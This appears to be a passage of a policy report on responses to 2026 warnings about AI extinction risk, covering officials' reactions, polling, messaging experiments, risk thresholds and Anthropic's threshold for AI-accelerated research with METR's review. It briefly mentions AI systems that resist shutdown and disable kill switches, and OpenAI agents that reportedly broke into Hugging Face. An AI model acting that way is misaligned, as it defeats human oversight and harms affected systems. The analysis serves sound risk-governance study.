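### How did officials respond?

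The table sorts the responses by whether they most resemble alarm, dismissal or proportionate action. The details come from Solender, Reuters, Common Dreams and two further reports, The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

| Type | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Called for a special session of Congress on AI |
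| Alarm | Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, Democrat | Proposed to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Alarm | William Lawrence, Democratic candidate for the House | Called for a pause on AI models and data centres |
| Dismissal | President Donald Trump | Had no concerns of this kind |
| Dismissal | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Called the warnings fear of data centres and change |
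| Dismissal | Unnamed senior Democrat on a committee | Said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" |
| Measured | Sen. Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Measured | Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat | Promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems |
| Measured | Sen. Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Called for mandatory safeguards and testing |
| Measured | Sens. Ted Cruz and John Thune, Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | Began drafting a bill on catastrophic risks |

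The first group is mixed. A special session sounds dramatic, but it would take little effort and would not commit Congress to anything. The ban is far more drastic, but Sanders and Casar had announced it the week before Coxon resigned, so it was not a reaction to his warning.

Whether a pause is an overreaction depends on which estimate of extinction risk one accepts. Suppose a pause would cost $2 trillion in delayed benefits and remove a hundredth of the risk. If eight billion lives are valued at $2.2 million each, that reduction would be worth about $18 trillion at Hubinger's 10% estimate and about $0.7 trillion at the superforecasters' 0.38%. An official who accepts Hubinger's estimate can therefore support a pause on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. A permanent ban is harder to justify because it would also give up the possible benefits of a safe superintelligence.

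Lawrence expressed the clearest alarm. He said "even a 5% chance" was too much, whether of a bioweapon on the loose, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, or an AI hacker bringing down the economy. The losses differ enormously, but the response is the same for all three, much as it was under Cheney's one-percent doctrine.

None of those who dismissed the warnings has publicly given a probability of their own. Michael argued that market competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could contain the risks. He also had reasons to discount anything Anthropic said, because the company was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. He said the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

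The unnamed Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. By that standard, no warning of extreme danger could persuade anyone, however good the evidence. Trump also opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. That possible downside should be considered, but someone who sees no risk from AI has nothing to weigh it against.

The moderate proposals were cheap, but some might not have reduced the risk much. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI, so support for the committee is a poor sign that someone takes the danger seriously. A kill switch works only if the AI can't disable it, and a system that resists shutdown is one of the things researchers fear most. Mandatory testing could work like an action threshold if the law specified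 in advance which results would block a model.

Lawmakers did little right away. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027. If Hubinger is right that present models pose little risk, a few months' delay adds little immediate risk, but it also means any new law takes effect later. California enacted rules for independent auditors of AI products that week, too soon for the warnings to have prompted them.

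On 11 September Solender said federal lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage, and by early December no major bill to regulate advanced AI had become law.

### Did public opinion move?

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) appeared two weeks after the Common Dreams article about 63%. The two figures come from different questions and neither measures change, so they don't show that fear surged, even though some headlines gave that impression.

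The closest earlier figure for public belief is from October 2025, when YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% answered somewhat or very likely. Politico's pollster, Public First, asked instead how large the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. In that poll, 17% said "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", a total of 63%.

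The comparison doesn't show whether belief rose or fell. Counting "moderate" answers as belief gives a rise of ten points, but someone who sees a 5% chance could reasonably choose that word. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" gives 37%, a fall of 16 points.

How a poll words its answers matters just as much within a single period. In a poll of 3,008 voters by The Argument, an online magazine, only about a quarter called AI extinction likely in early June 2026, half the share in the Yahoo poll eight months earlier. The college graduates who had to write a percentage in 2022 gave a median of 2%. The 17% who chose "almost certain" in September fit the definition of alarm, since their answer is far above nearly every expert's estimate. But nobody knows how many would have said the same in August.

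People can worry about something they think is unlikely, so their concern about extinction doesn't show how likely they think it is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov (2023) found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned in November 2023 that AI will "cause the end of the human race". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a survey with the same wording found 36% a year later. Some of the gap between 36% and Quinnipiac's combined 73% probably comes from the wording, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "cause the end of".

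YouGov's trend data are the best evidence that concern rose. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. The rise took place over three years, so the warnings can't explain all of it. Some of it may reflect dislike of a president who champions the technology. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar split in a poll taken on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

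Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after the warnings whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did, a difference well within the usual polling error. The question was about daily life, not extinction, so the results show only that the warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general.

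Policy preferences hardly seem to have moved. Answers about whether AI is developing too fast were already high:

- 59% in January, in a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026)
- 71% in early May, according to YouGov (2026)
- 65% around 1 June, in another YouGov poll
- 64% in late September, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*

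The drop between the two YouGov polls is probably an artefact. The May answers add up to 100% and the June answers to 88%, so about 12% of people in June seem to have given no opinion. Among the June respondents who gave one, 74% said "too fast". Whether or not the drop is real, the September figure is no higher than the spring ones.

Support for a pause varies much more with the answer choices a poll offers than with the poll's date. One poll in the table, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), predates the warnings. It was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The Data for Progress poll of likely voters came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably took place before the resignation.

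| When | Pollster | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Bryson Gillette | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Early September 2026 | Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
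| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Many people who accept a pause when it is the only restriction offered probably prefer slowing down when they can choose it. This explains the table better than support for a pause falling by more than half in a month, during the loudest warnings about AI so far. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

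Safety rules were already popular before September. In October 2025, 76% of adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, according to *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll by Demand Progress, another campaign group. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The Quinnipiac question is different and arguably harder to agree to, so support may have grown somewhat, but it had little room to grow.

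SmarterArticles asks why people who say that AI may destroy humanity keep using it. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and lowers the probability of extinction by practically nothing, so under the cost rule these users have no reason to stop. They do have a reason to want a law that binds everyone, and most of them say they want one.

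AI may not decide many votes, though. In The Argument's June poll, only 6% of voters named it among their two most important issues. When 86% of voters support safety standards but few care much about them, a politician loses little by waiting until next year. If the warnings changed public opinion in a way that matters to Congress, the change is probably in that 6% figure, and asking the same question again would measure it.

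## Which ways of stating a changing AI estimate lead to proportionate action?

The September warnings combined too many influences to show the effect of any single wording. Randomized experiments can separate those influences. Several have tested messages about AI catastrophe, but nearly all measured worry or support for regulation, which doesn't show whether a response is proportionate. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people saw an AI estimate rise, so working out how to announce such a revision means combining the AI experiments with those on floods, medicines and house insurance.

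### What the AI message experiments measured

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers call extinction the weakest theme in every demographic group, but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth of six.

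This method only ranks messages against one another, so even if all 18 would persuade someone to sign a petition, one would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers work in advocacy and want to mobilise the public, and the ranking may help them do that. But it is a poor guide to which messages lead to proportionate action, because someone who demands a law out of worry about jobs will demand the same law whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 10%.

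AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* came closer to measuring the effect of a stated probability. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The mean rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. People rated one of the eleven, a dummy argument about AI composing music, among the most compelling. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is mostly noise.

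The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader suggested in a comment that this was because it cited an expert estimate such as 5%, while the median participant started at 11% and would have had to lower their estimate to move toward the experts. If that is right, news that experts had raised their estimate from 5% to 10% could lower the estimate of someone who already believed 25%, and alarm only people who had been below 10%. This explanation is a guess based on very few people, but it would be easy to test.

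In the first round, AI Impacts presented each argument with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. A newspaper that reports a higher forecast and then quotes two critics might therefore leave its readers less worried than before.

The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard a much longer case. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes and then took questions for about 50. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because the form offered seven ranges and the median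 moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, Soares is one of its two authors, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The lowest range was "under 5%", so a tenfold rise from 0.4% to 4% would not have shown up.

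Asking people whether they have changed their minds seems to produce larger effects than comparing their answers before and after. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Only a third of the Harvard audience raised their estimates after an hour, though the audience's estimates had started much higher.

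Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

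Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. This is good evidence that an honest report of a rising extinction estimate won't crowd out the public's other worries about AI, at least after one reading, but it doesn't cover governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings could shift funding and regulators' attention even if individuals keep caring about both present harms and extinction.

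### One revision in six versions

Suppose a respected panel estimated a year ago that AI had a 5% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, within ten years, and now puts that chance at 10%. The estimate has risen by 5 percentage points, which is also a doubling.

Under the cost rule, any measure that removes a fixed share of the risk is now worth twice as much. At $2.2 million per death, removing a hundredth of the risk was worth about $880 billion over the decade at the old estimate and is worth about $1.76 trillion at the new one. The revision should change minds about measures that cost between those two sums, because cheaper measures were already worthwhile and more expensive ones still aren't. A good announcement would lead people to accept roughly double the cost for removing the same share of the risk, which is a stricter test than whether it worries them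 more.

| Version | How it might read | Where the closest evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio alone | The risk of an AI catastrophe has doubled. | Medicines and health news |
| Both numbers with the time window | The chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years has risen from 5% to 10%. | Flood and house insurance, and indirectly AI Impacts' poll |
| Yearly odds | The chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year has risen from about 0.5% to about 1%. | Flood insurance |
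| Comparison with a tolerated risk | Your yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has risen from five to ten times the limit British regulators set for a nuclear plant. | Air bags and chemical plants |
| Worst-case story | It is 2031, and the hospital where you work has had no power for nine days. | Satellite cyberattacks, and focus groups on AI |
| Both numbers with an action and its effect | The chance in the next ten years has risen from 5% to 10%. Testing every new model independently would cost $10 billion a year and lower it to about 9%. | House insurance and icy roads, and focus groups on AI |

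For its length, "the risk has doubled" would probably move the most people, as relative figures do in medicine. But readers would have to supply the baseline, and college graduates surveyed in 2022 put the chance of extinction at 2% or at 1 in 30 million depending on how the question was asked. The same person might therefore take a doubling to mean 4% or 1 in 15 million. Some readers would be alarmed and others unconcerned, and neither reaction would depend much on the panel's estimate.

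Readers who get both numbers and the time window should at least remember them correctly, as readers of the mushroom story did, but they may not act on them much. In the flood experiments, purchases rose by at least 15 percentage points as the ten-year chance went from 1% to 10%, but by only about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of risk across the whole range tested. On those figures, going from 5% to 10% would raise purchases by only 2 to 8 percentage points, even though the insurance would have doubled in value.

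Yearly odds would weaken the response further, since people bought less flood insurance when told of a 1% yearly chance than when told the equivalent chance over five years or more. They are also misleading for AI, because dividing ten years of risk evenly assumes that next year is as dangerous as the tenth. Forecasters expect most of the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet. The four AI models that gave 6% by 2050 gave only 0.01% for the next twelve months. Someone who reads "1% a year" could worry too much now and too little in 2033.

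Comparisons with tolerated risks were popular in September. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison makes 10% vivid, which should make readers less likely to dismiss it. But few people would board at 5% or even 0.1%, so the comparison can't convey that a rise from 5% to 10% doubles the risk. It also leaves out benefits, which lead society to accept more risk from some activities than from others.

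A writer can also make almost any estimate look acceptable or alarming by choosing what to compare it with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the limit for an accident killing 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. The British nuclear limit in the table, 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is at least a limit on the same thing, one person's chance of death. The air-bag and chemical-plant studies suggest that several comparisons along a scale would work better than any single one, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI.

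Recent evidence for worst-case stories is stronger. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that helps people write a story about their own lives after a disaster, with an AI model suggesting details that fit their job and family. One experiment covered cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and the other a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). In both, the personal story made the problem feel closer than an expert's story did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Support for policy rose by about half a standard deviation in the satellite experiment but by only 0.16 standard deviations in the science funding experiment.

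The stories made the issue feel closer mostly to people who would otherwise have felt that it had little to do with them, so such stories should be good at reducing dismissal. But the experiments were not about AI catastrophe, and no participant read a probability. The arsenic and electric-shock studies suggest that people are less sensitive to the probability of an outcome when the outcome is vivid, so a story about a hospital without power would probably affect readers as much at 5% as at 10%, and nearly as much at 0.01%.

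A true story may justify more worry than an invented one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people used dials to rate messages as they listened. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei persuaded liberals but not conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and people who had thought the future dangers implausible began to take them seriously. Engagious gives no sample size, and other parts of the script also changed. Still, some of the extra worry was justified, because a real incident, unlike an invented blackout, is evidence about the risk.

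The last version, which adds an action and its effect to the two numbers, looks the most promising. In the Adelaide experiment, where people saw what each option would cost and how much risk it would remove, 62% chose one of the two options with the lowest total cost. In the road-salting game, people made better decisions when the advice included a probability. Focus group participants supported six specific policies, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Ignoring the size of the risk is harmless when the measures are cheap, since they are worthwhile at both 5% and 10%, but it would be a serious fault in deciding on a pause.

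The claim that testing would cut the chance from 10% to 9% is even harder to justify than the 10% estimate, because it also requires a forecast of what testing would achieve. A writer can avoid that claim by saying that testing at $10 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year chance by about 0.006 percentage points. That is a tiny share of both the panel's old and new estimates, so this wording would also make clear that testing was a good idea before the revision.

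### Who should set a limit for AI?

With an action threshold, decision makers would agree on the response before the estimate changes, as they do with Japan's earthquake alerts and the asteroid rules. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds that could apply to AI companies. A risk threshold limits the probability of harm, for example by barring a new model from raising the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

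They recommend using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable, traces the steps from a capability to a disaster, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on tests of what models can do, because those are far more reliable than estimates of risk. They also recommend stating any limit on AI's contribution to an existing danger as an absolute increase, which fits the cost rule.

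Even an absolute limit can fail if the baseline moves. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to half a percentage point to the ten-year risk over models already on sale. Ten releases could then raise the risk from 5% to 10% without any of them breaking the rule. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and warn that a company allowed to count its competitors' expected models could use their recklessness to excuse its own. American reactor rules avoid much of this problem by limiting the total risk as well as each increase.

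Companies could set the risk limit themselves, and in 2024 sixteen of them promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim to set it, because most of the people exposed to the risk are not customers or shareholders. Setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a company that must stop at 1% will be tempted to estimate 0.9%. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to split the estimate into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and give each step to a different assessor.

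Whoever picks the assessors may still decide the result. If a law required a halt once the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 passed 1%, development would continue under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but stop under the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

Proving that a system is below a limit is also very hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor had to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). To be 99.99% confident, they would have to be about 99.9986% confident in each. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion would make this easier, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed when the potential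 harm is catastrophic.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years used to. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

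That last provision addresses the main weakness of a fixed trigger. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even the pace of progress is a late sign that AI is speeding up research. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so doubling its overall pace might take AI that makes each researcher about ten times as fast.

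People with access to different evidence disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its risk report | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
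| 2 November | Anthropic, in its share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly met it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic had already met it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, describing its newest model | That model alone did not meet it, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended prospectus | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall pace |

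METR calculated from the private version of the August report that the factor was 1.97. "Less than 2" was therefore true, but readers of the public version could not have known how close to 2 the factor was. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company had not met the threshold in July.

The announcement did little to help people respond proportionately. Zinner found it in a securities filing and could find no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In the terms of the six versions, the public got a ratio without a baseline risk, and the ratio was a doubling in the pace of research, which does not translate into a probability of catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July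 models was low, and regards the threshold as an early warning.

The planned response is modest. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and by its own systems, and publish further risk reports with outside review. It does not plan to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, and the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its argument is reasonable, because a company that stops while its competitors continue may give up its influence and remove very little risk. The same argument implies that a company's own threshold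 cannot substitute for a law.

Anthropic also sets the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. The new definition may well be better, but a limit that the company can change between reports protects the public less than one set by a regulator.

Outside checking has improved, within limits that Anthropic sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers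 go faster. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models. A government inspector could see the same evidence without an invitation from the company, and could check other companies too.

Better access would not have removed the uncertainty. METR's range for the true speed-up, about 1.3 to 3 times, includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2, so a rule to act at 2 leaves people free to argue either way. A rule could instead set how likely a crossing must be before people act. If acting too late is ten times as bad as acting needlessly, action is worthwhile once the chance that the company has crossed the threshold exceeds about 9%. The factor of ten is an assumption, but under such a rule METR's finding that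 a crossing by July was plausible would probably have been enough to start the monitoring.

Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, passing a risk limit should inform decisions but not determine them, for instance by requiring a company to notify the regulator or run more tests. Those steps do little harm if the estimate turns out to be wrong. A rise in a panel's estimate from 5% to 10% could reasonably trigger them automatically, while a halt to development would need stronger evidence or an explicit decision by the regulator.
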